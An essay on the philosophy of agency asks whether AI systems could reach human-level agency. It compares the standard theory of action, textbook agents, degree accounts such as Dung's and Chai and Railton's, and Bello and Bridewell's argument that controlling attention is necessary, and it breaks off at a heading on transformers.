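# Whether artificial agents can reach human-level agency, and what would count as evidence for it

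## What agency is and what "human-level" could mean

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "agent" more broadly, for programs and robots that take in information about their surroundings and respond to it. The "AI agents" that companies now sell are language models (neural networks that produce text) running inside software that engineers call a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools and a memory, and lets it act and observe in a loop.

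Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems could be agents in the way that people are. One position holds that human-level agency depends on attention, the capacity to select what guides one's thought and action and to control that selection. The central operation in the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, is also called attention, but it is far from obvious that the two share more than a name. The disagreement is partly about the machines, but a good part of it is about what "agency" means. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that when the Canadian consortium IVADO brought philosophers and AI researchers together in May 2026, their disputes about AI often turned out to be disputes about what agency is.

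### The standard theory of action

The standard view in the philosophy of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who both explained action in terms of intentional action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, you intentionally turn on a light and thereby unintentionally alert a burglar. Alerting him is still an action of yours, because the same event is intentional when described as turning on the light. A sneeze is not an action, because it isn't intentional under any description.

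Davidson added an account of what makes an action intentional. On his account, a person's reason for acting consists of a "pro-attitude" (anything from an urge to a sense of duty) toward actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called the pair a primary reason and, according to a set of Notre Dame notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, also held that primary reasons cause actions. For example, you want the room lit and believe that flipping the switch will light it, and together the want and the belief cause you to flip it.

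People often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. A man may visit his aunt because he is fond of her or because she is rich, and either reason would make sense of the visit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson argued that only causation can distinguish the reason the man acted on from the other.

Together, these claims give the standard theory of agency, which holds that an agent is a being whose beliefs, desires and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. The hard part has been explaining what "in the right way" means. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His state of mind caused exactly the movement he intended, but the slip was something that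 happened to him rather than something he did. In a companion example from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew driving off to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. We would naturally say that the climber lacks control of his hand, which is one reason control matters so much in the argument about attention. The cognitive scientists Paul Bello and Will Bridewell distinguish three kinds of control.

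Davidson (2001) recalls in *Essays on Actions and Events* that his first paper contained an "optimistic footnote" looking forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action, and that he later gave up the hope. He also concedes that his essay on what makes an event an agent's action makes a central request for an analysis that "goes unanswered". Anyone who measures a machine against the standard theory is therefore using an incomplete account of agency.

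### The textbook agent and the intentional stance

AI textbooks ask for much less. For Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Its behaviour is a function *f*: *P*\* → *A*, which assigns an action to every possible history of percepts (the inputs the agent has received so far). A rational agent is one that picks, for each history *p*, the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure *M*, given *p* and its built-in knowledge *K*:

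*f*(*p*) = argmax over *a* in *A* of E[*M* | *p*, *K*, *a*]

Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If the measure awards a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, this rule is rational. If the measure also deducts a point for every move, the rule is irrational, because the machine keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt sucked up, a rational agent will dump the dirt out and suck it up again. The measure scores states of the environment, and an artificial agent's designer chooses the measure.

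Russell and Norvig offer this notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a theory of what agents really are. They grant that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", though this would explain little about the calculator.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach lies somewhere between the two. We can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics or from what it was designed to do. We can also adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, the success of these predictions makes it right to attribute beliefs and desires to the thing. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives examples of when the stance is useful. A chess program is sometimes easier to understand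 if we suppose that it wants to capture the queen. The stance doesn't help with a table, which does not move, or with a calculator, because supposing that it wants to be correct teaches us nothing new about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who think successful prediction is not enough and that the thing must have the right internal states, with the right contents.

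### A thermostat, an ant and a promise

A thermostat is an agent by the textbook definition. Its sensor is the thermometer and its actuator is the heating switch. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's slides based on Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. From the intentional stance, the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18. We can predict its behavior well enough this way, but we can predict it just as well from the wiring diagram, which is no harder to use. On a realist reading of the standard theory, the thermostat is not an agent, because it has one kind of internal state, which leads to one kind of response. Nothing in it could combine the information that the room is cold with a different desire, such as saving gas.

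Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, described the ant in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). As it crosses a beach, its track winds around pebbles and ripples in the sand. Someone who saw only the track might look for an elaborate plan behind it. Simon attributed the track's complexity to the beach, because the ant is simple and just heads roughly for home, going around whatever is in the way. The ant plainly meets the textbook definition of an agent. The intentional stance also works if we attribute to the ant only a wish to get home, since a separate reason for every bend wouldn't help us predict its path on another beach. The standard theory doesn't settle whether the ant is an agent, because its behaviour may come from a desire that represents a goal or from a simpler drive that represents nothing.

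Simon's point also applies to software. A program's long, intricate record of work may owe much of its intricacy to the error messages, test results and instructions it encountered. One way to find out is to change the program's environment. Russell and Norvig describe the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then comes out to pull it inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again. She will repeat this through dozens of interventions, which shows that her seemingly prudent inspection is a fixed routine.

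Suppose a woman has promised to drive a friend to the airport at five in the morning, but when the alarm rings she would much rather sleep. By the textbook definition, she is rational if she does what scores best on a given measure, so she should stay in bed if the measure is comfort and get up if it is keeping promises. But no designer has chosen a measure for her, and deciding what should count is a large part of what she is doing when the alarm rings. Using the intentional stance, we can correctly predict that she will be there because she believes she promised and wants to keep her word, but we can predict the same of a driverless taxi booked for five.

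The standard theory comes closest. Her sense of obligation is a pro-attitude, and it causes her to get up. The theory can even account for the morning she fails to get up, because Davidson held that the reason with the greatest causal strength need not be the one the agent thinks best. If she sleeps on while judging that she ought to go, she still acts intentionally. But a belief and a desire don't capture the fact that she settled the question when she gave her word, and a settled question guides her differently from a strong wish. Largely for this sort of reason, most philosophers of action now follow Michael Bratman and others in treating intentions as states that do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Davidson himself first thought intending would be simple to explain, but he came to find it the hardest of these notions.

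### Whether agency has a threshold

The three accounts place the boundary between agents and non-agents differently, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. A threshold account gives necessary and sufficient conditions for being an agent. On a degree account, systems have more or less agency, possibly in several respects at once.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that a system must cross a threshold to count as an agent. They define agents as systems that things can be "up to". For example, it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings) and its external environment. The agent's own actions and goals alter these factors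 in turn. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not qualify, but thought that a suitable architecture with added tool-using modules might. They insist on a threshold because whether a system is an agent changes how people should treat it. In their view, we rely on machines but trust agents, and only agents of our own sort should get responsibilities without fail-safes.

They are replying to John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who argue that treating agency as a matter of dimensions and degrees is more realistic and more useful for the ethics of AI. Several speakers at the IVADO symposium agreed. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, for instance, separated minimal agency (goal-directed, adaptive behaviour) from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to assess and revise these in light of reasons. Facal also reports Sebo's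 warning against holding AI systems to stricter standards than humans.

The argument from trust does not obviously need a threshold. Parents trust a twelve-year-old with the dishes but not with the car, and the child differs from an adult driver only in degree. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil cite language models' tendency to give answers unrelated to the question as one indication that the models are not agents, but this is unconvincing because people confabulate too. Defenders of a threshold are right, however, that the word "agent" is no longer useful if every motion-sensitive light switch scores above zero. Dung, who favours degrees, accepts this and sets a floor by holding that a system with no goal-directedness at all is not an agent, whatever else it can do. The remaining dispute is mostly about how high the floor should be. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran places it at self-maintaining life,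 so that bacteria are agents and no present robot is.

### Five dimensions and seven capacities

Dung's proposal is the more detailed of two recent accounts that treat agency as a matter of degree. It places each system along five dimensions. A system has minimal *goal-directedness* if it seeks certain states in many different situations and maintains them despite disturbance, with "seeks" understood in Dennett's sense. A highly goal-directed system represents the value of different outcomes separately from which actions lead to them, and selects the action with the highest expected value. A system acting from habit, by contrast, has merely learned that certain actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists test for the difference in animals by making a reward worthless and watching whether the animal keeps working for it.

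*Autonomy* begins with the ability to start acting unprompted, which neither a television nor ChatGPT has. It increases as the system's behaviour depends more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in, and as it acquires goals nobody intended. *Efficacy*, or direct impact on the world, depends on how much human involvement the system needs to have an effect. At the lowest level, the system only supplies information that a person acts on; at higher levels, it acts under a person's supervision; at the highest, it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring. *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which an outcome has when it is worth having for what it makes possible later, even if for nothing else. It increases with the length of time over which the system can keep a plan coherent.

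The last dimension is *acting for reasons*. Dung calls it "intentionality", a word philosophers also use for the property of being about something. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether these conditions are necessary. Beliefs here are informational states that can combine with different desires and adjust to new evidence.

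Dung's criteria are definite enough to apply to a robot vacuum cleaner and a coding agent (a language model in a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code), although Dung scores neither. The vacuum cleaner considered here learns a map of the room, starts itself from time to time to check for dust, and switches off when the floor is clean.

| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
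| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it restores a clean floor whenever dust returns | At least minimal: it tries other routes when a repair fails. Whether it weighs outcomes or runs on habit is unclear |
| Autonomy | Minimal: it starts itself and learns a map, but acquires no new goals | Lacking at the outset, since it waits for a request, though it may then work alone for a long time |
| Direct impact on the world | High within its small domain | Low: it changes files and runs programs itself, but in a virtual environment |
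| Long-term planning | None, if its maker hard-wired the return to the charger | Present: it orders steps by what each makes possible, and it learned to do so |
| Acting for reasons | None | Open: it can state and revise reasons in text, which does not settle whether they are reasons for the system |

The vacuum cleaner scores higher on two dimensions and the coding agent on at least one. By Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, so neither has more agency than the other, which a single scale would not show.

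Two of the scores look odd, though. The preference for physical effects is hard to justify, because a coding agent that deletes a company's customer records changes the world far more than a vacuum cleaner does. Russell and Norvig hold that the difference between real and artificial environments matters less than the complexity of the relation between behaviour, percepts and the measure of success. The autonomy score is also rather shallow, because an engineer could lift the coding agent over the minimum by attaching a timer that starts it every morning.

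Where the goals come from seems to matter more. Chai and Railton observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) that humans still specify most of the goals of AI systems. For example, a passenger names a destination or an engineer assigns a coding task, and the system works out only the sub-goals and the steps. Animals and people revise their final goals as well as their sub-goals.

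Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, also describe agency as a profile, and they list seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it;
2. having or acquiring goals, and directing resources toward them;
3. assigning expected values to the available actions;
4. selecting and starting an action on that basis;
5. planning sequences of action and monitoring oneself in carrying them out;
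6. learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened;
7. doing all this more or less without outside control.

The list separates abilities that Dung combines under a high level of goal-directedness, and it makes learning an item of its own. Chai and Railton see learning as close to the purpose of agency, since every action based on an expectation also tests that expectation. They see little reason to deny that even a sponge larva is an agent, since it can swim toward light, dodge threats and find a place to anchor on a reef with only the precursor of a nervous system. They place self-reflection and self-regulation in the light of norms outside the seven items, under "more sophisticated agency", together with episodic memory, logical reasoning and an understanding of other minds. The woman with the promise needs several of these more sophisticated abilities, unlike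 the vacuum cleaner, which needs none.

### Two senses of "human-level"

Agency is easy to confuse with intelligence, consciousness and moral responsibility. Dung counts bacteria as minimal agents without counting them as intelligent, and Barandiaran has suggested that present AI is intelligence without agency. The definition of agency does not include consciousness, since none of its five dimensions mentions experience, but whether a full agent could in fact lack experience is an open question. Moral responsibility also requires the ability to act on moral reasons, so a cat that pushes a glass off a table has acted but is not morally to blame.

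"Human-level" can mean two things. A system is human-level *in performance* if it achieves what a human agent achieves on the same tasks, by whatever internal means. It is human-level *in kind* if it has the capacities that make human action agency, such as choosing for reasons and keeping to a choice. Philosophers disagree about which capacities these are. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them, while Bratman emphasizes policies that govern a person's conduct over time. Being human-level in kind should not require being made of the same material, because excluding a silicon machine that worked in every functional respect as a person does would settle the question by stipulation.

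An artificial agent could match a person's work on a task without having her capacity to keep to a choice. Suppose a software developer tells a colleague on Monday that she will repair a fault in the billing program by Friday. On Wednesday a more interesting job comes up, and she considers it but turns it down because she gave her word. A coding agent receives the same fault and deadline, and on Friday both repairs pass the same tests. But suppose the agent kept at the task only because the instruction was in the text it received at every step. If the instruction were deleted on Wednesday, the agent would turn to whatever the text then mentioned, with no trace of having dropped the task. The developer might also lose her note and forget, but when her colleague reminded her, she could recognise that she had broken a promise, and apologise or explain why something else had to come first. Whether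 actual coding agents work like this is an empirical question.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi went further at the IVADO symposium. According to Facal, she argued that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their resemblance to agents reflects statistical patterns in human language. She is right to warn against inferring these states from the resemblance. But her claim that the models lack them needs a separate argument, since a system that reproduces statistical patterns might have acquired beliefs in the process. A follower of Dennett would add that the developer and the coding agent behaved differently as soon as someone deleted a line. If two systems behaved alike under every such change, it would be hard to say how they differed in kind. Equal performance on one task is therefore weak evidence that two systems are the same in kind. The evidence gets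 stronger if they still perform equally when circumstances vary, particularly in ways that would expose a fixed routine, as the entomologist's changes did with the wasp.

An agent can also be human-level in kind without performing at a human level. A person with locked-in syndrome who can move only her eyes is still an agent of the human kind, though she scores very low on direct impact and would fail nearly every practical task on which engineers compare machines with people.

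## Why control of attention might be necessary for human-level agency

A woman with locked-in syndrome can still choose which of two visitors to listen to. This is attention in the psychological sense, which is different from the attention mechanism in transformers. Psychological attention can also shift involuntarily. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Attention* describes experiments in which people heard two voices through headphones and repeated one of them aloud. Hearing the other voice say their name could still capture their attention. Control of attention is the ability to direct one's attention in line with one's goals and norms (standards of what one ought to do).

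The philosopher Wayne Wu argues that every action involves attention. Bello and Bridewell (2017), in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, count him as an ally but defend a different claim, that no agent can be human-level in kind without control of attention. Wu's claim covers more agents but requires only that they use attention, not that they control it, so it could be true even if theirs is false.

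### The many-many problem

Suppose two balls lie in front of you and you could kick either one with either foot. You have two inputs (the sight of each ball) and two possible responses (a kick with each foot). That makes four possible kicks, and you can't do them all at once. To act, you must link an input to a response. Wu calls this the many-many problem and bases a theory of action on it in a 2011 paper, "Confronting Many-Many Problems". The inputs can also be memories or thoughts, and the response can be mental, such as committing a face to memory.

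*Wu, Movements of the Mind. Post 1* uses "bias" for any internal factor that explains why an agent takes one possible action rather than another. Your intention to kick the red ball with your left foot is a bias, but some biases are unintended. *Prècis of Movements of the Mind* gives the example of a moderator at an academic talk who tends to pick professors before students when she scans the room for raised hands.

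The link to attention comes from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described attention as the mind's taking possession of one of several possible objects, which involves withdrawing from some things in order to deal effectively with others. If the sight of the red ball guides your kick, you have selected the ball in order to deal with it, and for Wu, selecting it in this way is attending to it. The philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings, reviewing Wu's 2014 book on attention, traces this idea to Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann, who argued in 1987 that attention exists because a creature has to connect a target to a response, not because the brain has limited capacity. Neither of them claimed that attention simply is selection for action.

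To argue that all actions have this structure, Wu contrasts them with pure reflexes. In a pure reflex the stimulus allows only one response, as when a tap below the knee makes the leg jerk. An action need not have happened, so anyone who acts has more than one possibility open to her, even if the only alternative is to do nothing.

*Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) disputes this point in *Movements of the Mind* (2023), the book in which Wu develops the theory. It objects that causes make some intentional actions inevitable, so these actions can't be solutions to a choice among causally possible alternatives. A father who sees his child step in front of a car may be unable to do anything except grab her, but he still grabs her intentionally. Wu could perhaps answer that the relevant alternatives are the ones the father's abilities leave open, such as grabbing with the other hand. The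 objection also doesn't apply to Wu's weaker thesis that most actions of interest to philosophers solve a selection problem.

### Actions without attention

Jennings and the philosopher Bence Nanay challenged the link between action and attention in "Action without attention" (2016), with examples of actions that pose no many-many problem. Jennings had made a similar case in an earlier talk, summarised in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Attention, Action, and Responsibility*. A practised driver who is driving out of habit isn't choosing among several pairings of target and response, but we hold her responsible for her driving, which suggests that she is acting. A sleepwalker eating ice cream does select among targets and responses, but without attention. Neither behaviour is a reflex. Jennings also cited evidence that during skilled performance, experts can do something else, such as hold a conversation,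 and the relevant parts of the prefrontal cortex are less active. Sebastian Watzl, a philosopher of attention, gives the example of coming home and switching on the light in a familiar room without focusing on the switch.

Wu (2019), in *Action always involves attention*, answered that Jennings and Nanay had misunderstood what a pure reflex is, and that practice makes attention automatic without removing it. Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* adds a reason to distrust our impressions of when we are attending. People move their eyes one to three times a second, or between about 61,000 and 184,000 times in a waking day, and they notice very few of these movements. So if someone isn't aware of attending to a light switch, that is weak evidence that she isn't attending to it. Her hand goes to the right place on the wall, so her own sight or memory must be guiding it, and Wu asks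 why we shouldn't call that automatic attention.

Wu is right that the evidence about experts does not establish Jennings's claim that people can act without attention. A driver who can talk while she drives is making little effort to attend to the road, but when she steers around a parked van she still uses the van's position and ignores the colour of the house behind it. However, Wu calls this attention mainly because textbooks define attention as the selection of information for further processing. That definition is so broad that it is hard to see what could count as an action without attention.

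The philosopher Denis Buehler (2018) argues in *A Dilemma for ‘Selection‐for‐Action’* that Wu must either deny clear cases of captured attention or count many inattentive episodes as attentive. For instance, a whistle may distract a footballer for a split second even if he does nothing about it. If merely registering the whistle is enough of a response to count as attention, then many other things count too, including the peripheral sight of the goalkeeper that helps him walk to the penalty spot.

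Buehler (2022), in *Seeing Circles*, also denies that scientists share Wu's broad conception, and he relies on a 2009 experiment by Joo and colleagues. Participants watched a rapid stream of characters and had to report a digit. Soon afterwards, two groups of circles flashed up, and participants had to judge which group had the larger average size. Normally, people who have just spotted one target miss a second one that follows 200 to 600 milliseconds later. Psychologists call this the attentional blink and usually explain it by saying that attention is still occupied by the first target. But the participants judged the circles correctly 69.0% of the time when they also had to report the digit, and 68.9% when they didn't. Buehler takes this as evidence that they selected the circles for the task without attending to them. Wu replies that Joo and colleagues ruled out only *focused* attention,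 directed at single objects, and that Joo and colleagues themselves say people do best at this task with attention distributed over the whole display.

Wu has the better reading of that experiment. But Buehler's more general point still holds, because psychologists can study attention with tasks that clearly require it without believing that every selection for a task is attention.

Whether Wu or Jennings is right about what counts as attention matters little for human-level agency, because neither use of the word makes attention a mark of human agency. On Wu's broad use, bees attend, since they can respond selectively to a particular location, and so does the sleepwalker with the ice cream. On Jennings's narrower use, a skilled driver acts for long stretches without attending. In her review, Jennings raises a more promising question, which is whether the person does the selecting or it merely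 happens in her. She thinks attention may itself be a kind of action, in which a subject actively selects. Bello and Bridewell frame the issue differently, but they also look for something beyond selection, which they call control.

### Three kinds of control

Bello and Bridewell are dissatisfied with the textbook definition of a rational agent because it doesn't distinguish a murderer from a sleepwalker who makes the same movements. They propose sorting agents by the kind of control each agent has over what it does.

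An agent with *control0* maps stimuli to responses in a fixed way. It represents variables that its designer chose in advance, and a built-in principle such as maximizing utility or minimizing cost determines its response. A thermostat, a car's cruise control and an aeroplane's autopilot all work like this. A system can learn this mapping through training and still have only control0. Bello and Bridewell think that nearly all AI systems that acted in the world in 2017 were of this kind, and that it is wrong even to say that such systems "select" their actions.

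An agent with *control1* can cope when its fixed preferences don't settle what to do. It generates possibilities that go beyond what it already knows, evaluates them, and acts on the result. Bello and Bridewell give the example of a deer whose thirst draws her to a stream while the smell of a bear drives her towards the forest. Her response depends on several factors, including how far away safety is, and on which of these she attends to.

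Their example from AI is Soar, a cognitive architecture (a general design for building agents, with fixed mechanisms for memory and decision). In each processing cycle, Soar takes in percepts, adds what its stored knowledge implies about them, and selects one operator, the step that can start an action. If its preferences don't pick out a single operator, Soar opens a substate, in which it simulates what the competing operators would lead to while it continues to monitor its surroundings. For example, a delivery robot running on Soar that had no preference between two corridors could work out where each one leads before moving.

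An agent with *control2* has explicit norms and can commit itself to a choice. The principle that determines what a control0 agent does is, for a control2 agent, a statement of what it ought to do. The agent can recall this norm, interpret it, weigh it against others and break it. For example, it might normally minimize costs but set that rule aside when it can't tell what its options would cost but their benefits are clear. It can also stick to its choice despite distractions, temptations and second thoughts about the situation. Bello and Bridewell's notion of commitment draws on a formal account by the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. People have control2, at least when they are awake.

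The distinctions are useful, but Bello and Bridewell overstate the contrast with the textbooks. They say that the actions of agents, as Russell and Norvig define them, are "inherently unconscious and involuntary". The textbook definition doesn't specify what goes on inside the agent, so a person who consults her norms before acting might also fit it. It is fair to complain that the definition fails to distinguish her from a sleepwalker, but the definition doesn't imply that every agent's actions are unconscious and involuntary.

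### The argument and what it claims

With these terms in place, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human-level agent can choose what to do in the light of norms, even when this means doing something other than what it was told, and it can stay committed to what it has chosen.
2. To choose in the light of norms, an agent must have the norms and the alternatives available in consciousness, or in something that does the same work, and must keep its attention on them while it applies one to the other.
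3. To stay committed, an agent must be able to direct its attention so as to guard against distraction and temptation.
4. Therefore, there is no human-level agency without control of attention.

The paper's conclusion restates the title's claim more carefully. Taken literally, the title conflicts with the paper's classification, which counts thermostats as agents of a sort even though they have no attention. The conclusion is also only a claim of necessity. If it is true, a machine that can't control its attention is not a human-level agent, but one that can might still fall short for another reason.

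Bello and Bridewell say more about what they mean by attention in a list of six requirements, taken from an earlier paper of theirs. A system has a rich capacity for attention if its attention

1. is limiting and selective;
2. can turn inward, to thoughts and memories, or outward;
3. is open both to capture and to intentional direction;
4. biases mental processing asymmetrically;
5. helps to integrate mental processing;
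6. helps to give the agent conscious access to information.

Bello and Bridewell credit Soar with the first three, since it selectively works out the consequences of operators, internally, when it reaches an impasse. The third is doubtful. An impasse sends Soar into a substate much as a loud noise makes a person turn their head, and Bello and Bridewell later say that the attention of control1 agents is "directed only accidentally". They think Soar clearly lacks the sixth, because nothing in it marks some information, including the norms that guide it, as available for reflection.

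The list has a different logical role from the main argument, because Bello and Bridewell claim that the six requirements are jointly *sufficient* for rich attention. A system that fails one of them might therefore still have rich attention, and meeting all six doesn't show that a system is a human-level agent. They make a separate claim of necessity about the sixth, that no artificial agent can properly choose unless it represents its alternatives explicitly in some analogue of consciousness. They are optimistic that awareness has an informational component that a program could supply, and that this would be enough for accountability.

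### ARCADIA

Bello and Bridewell have also tried to build such a system. ARCADIA is a cognitive architecture, developed at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, in which attention drives the processing. They introduced it in *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture* (Bridewell and Bello, 2015) because they knew of no existing architecture that implemented a sophisticated, general theory of human attention. By 2017 they said that it met the six requirements and had the three elements that control2 requires: a division between information that can become conscious and information that can't, an attentional mechanism that affects which information becomes conscious, and explicit knowledge that can influence the mechanism.

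Bridewell and Bello's demonstrations with ARCADIA are more modest. The 2015 paper is about perceiving objects. Their *Inattentional Blindness in a Coupled Perceptual–Cognitive System* models the finding that people who are busy counting the passes of a ball can fail to see a gorilla that appears among the players. The model shows how a system might orient itself, filter information by its relevance to the task, and devote more computation to some options than to others. *Time-Based Resource Sharing in ARCADIA* (O'Neill, Bridewell and Bello, 2018) models working memory by simulating a test in which people have to remember a series of items while doing another task in between.

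These are models of perception and memory, and none of them shows a system deciding whether to break a rule or keeping a resolution under temptation. They support the idea that attention can be built into a program, but they are far from showing that control2 can. Bello and Bridewell acknowledge that they presume something does the controlling without saying what it is, and that they cannot yet explain how an action the agent is considering becomes an intention.

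### What the sleepwalker lacked

Much of the support for the first premise comes from the case of Kenneth Parks, who killed his mother-in-law while sleepwalking. In Bello and Bridewell's roughly accurate telling, he got up, dressed, drove to his in-laws' house, took a knife from the kitchen, stabbed her, and then drove to a police station and reported having killed someone. We would call this murder if he had been awake, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal. His defence was non-insane automatism, which requires that the conduct was unconscious and involuntary. Bello and Bridewell infer that Parks lacked something that an accountable agent has. They think that if his actions and norms had been open to deliberation, he could have evaluated what he was doing and vetoed it.

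But they describe the case as one about responsibility. They say that Parks's driving and searching suggest he was an intelligent agent, but that he lacked something he needed to be a *moral* agent. They connect moral agency to human-level agency only in a footnote, which says that human agency, "at least typically", includes the capacity for moral agency. A four-year-old who hides a biscuit to eat later has acted for a reason and carried out a plan, although no court would try her. She may be a human-level agent without being morally responsible.

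A defender could reply that the court did more than excuse Parks. A man who kills because someone threatens his family acts voluntarily and may have an excuse, whereas Parks's defence was that he did not act voluntarily, which sounds like a lack of agency. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help the argument about attention much. If no belief and desire of Parks's caused his movements in the right way, then he performed no intentional action, like Davidson's climber whose hand slipped. The standard theory already explains what was missing without mentioning norms or attention.

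Another problem with relying on Parks is that he lacked awareness of what he was doing, the ability to stop himself and probably the intention to do it, so his case can't show which of the three matters. He was even attending in Wu's broad sense of the word, since he found a knife in a kitchen and steered a car.

In her talk, Jennings imagined a cleaner case, a person with "Super ADHD" who is awake and aware but can't direct her attention at all. She agreed that holding this person responsible would be out of place. But she didn't conclude that less attention always means less responsibility. A skilled boxer attends less to his punch than a beginner does, and may be more responsible for it because he controls his body better. Jennings tentatively suggested that responsibility requires attention as a characteristic of the person, not of the particular act. Someone in the audience then asked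 whether the person with Super ADHD would be a person at all. If we are inclined to say no, this imaginary case supports Bello and Bridewell better than the real one does. It also suggests that their thesis is about a capacity agents have, not one they must exercise every time they act.

### Acting well without consulting a norm

Bello and Bridewell illustrate choice with a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet and sees a sandwich on a shop counter. He may take it without much thought. He may remember that stealing is wrong, then either walk away or decide to break or reinterpret the rule and steal it anyway. Or he may reason that taking it would be stealing only because he doesn't have permission, and that buying is just one way to get permission, so he could ask to pay later.

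To apply the rule, he has to work out whether it covers things of this type and this particular sandwich, whether anyone has given permission explicitly or implicitly, and what would happen if he took it. Bello and Bridewell say that deciding whether permission is implied takes guided reasoning, which is impossible without sustained attention. This is plausible for people, who lose track of their reasoning when interrupted, but Bello and Bridewell don't argue that it holds in general. A program that works through the same questions needs to keep each answer available for the next question. Whether this counts as sustained attention depends on how broadly we use the term.

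It is also unclear how far explicit norms free an agent from fixed principles. The man's norms against stealing and starving can conflict. Bello and Bridewell suggest that an agent might rank its norms by their source, such as by putting religious injunctions above workplace rules. But that ranking is either built in, so the agent still relies on a fixed principle, or it is another explicit norm that the agent must have some way of weighing, and the weighing has to stop somewhere. A control2 agent can examine more of what guides it than a control1 agent can, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

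Habit and skill create a different difficulty. An honest woman in the same shop never considers stealing the sandwich. The norm doesn't cross her mind, but she is no less an agent than the man who debated with himself. Bello and Bridewell accept that norms can guide people unconsciously, an idea they trace back to Aristotle. They emphasize explicit norms because people can give them as reasons, and because norms are central to how we blame one another. But if someone asks the woman why she didn't take the sandwich, she can say that she doesn't steal. To give that reason, she only needs to be able to bring the norm to mind when asked.

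Wu's distinction between controlled and automatic features of an action helps explain how skilled action can be both. When you reach for a glass, you control which glass you reach for, because you intend to reach for that one. The exact rotation of your wrist is automatic, because you intend nothing about it. For Wu, a feature can't be controlled and automatic at the same time, but one action can have features of both kinds. In the same way, a driver can control where she is going while changing gears out of habit. The second premise is more defensible if it requires only that a human-level agent can turn its attention to its norms when something goes wrong or someone challenges it. Requiring explicit norms to guide every human action would be too much.

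### Other ways of keeping to a choice

The argument for the third premise uses the example of a woman who has committed to eating healthily. She goes into the nearest café, notices that she is hungry, and buys a doughnut because nothing else there would satisfy her. Bello and Bridewell say that if she had reflected on her commitment, she might have avoided the café or gone in with the explicit goal of not buying a doughnut. Either would require her to know how her surroundings, mental states and actions affect one another. People use such knowledge when they close a window so that they can write, or run through the shopping list to keep an unpleasant thought away. An agent with only control1 can't do this, because nothing it takes in can change the procedure it follows for making inferences and selecting actions.

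But controlling attention is only one way to resist a doughnut. Jennings's *Attention and Mental Control* lists focusing alongside other ways people control their own minds, such as drumming up motivation, inhibiting temptations and moving to a different environment. The dieter could also leave her money at home. The doughnuts might then hold her attention all afternoon, but she still wouldn't buy one. Bello and Bridewell could reply that she must have attended to her goal when she decided to leave the money behind. She probably did, but that makes attention necessary for forming the plan, whereas the third premise is about resisting the temptation. They could also count every arrangement that protects a commitment as a way of controlling attention, but then the premise would be true by definition and wouldn't help us work out how to build an agent.

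An artificial agent might not need protection from distraction. A program with enough capacity to evaluate every option at every step could reconsider its plans when it got a good reason to, without being distracted by anything irrelevant. It could abandon a goal, which a thermostat can't do, and it wouldn't have to avoid cafés the way the dieter does. Attention as Bello and Bridewell describe it is limiting, and they motivate ARCADIA partly by assuming that a system can't or shouldn't process all the information it has, an assumption that wouldn't hold for this program.

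Some theories of attention don't depend on limited capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes accounts in which attention is selective because an agent has to maintain a single coherent course of action. Even with unlimited computing power, a robot with one arm can't pick up two cups at once, so something has to determine which cup guides the arm. This is a good reason to think that the imaginary program would still need selection in Wu's sense, but not that it would need to *control* its selection to keep to a choice. People need that control because they are easily distracted and can think about only a few things at a time. For an agent without these limits, the argument would have to rest on the second premise, and therefore on the claim that nothing can reason about whether a norm applies without sustained attention.

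## How a transformer computes attention and is made into an agent

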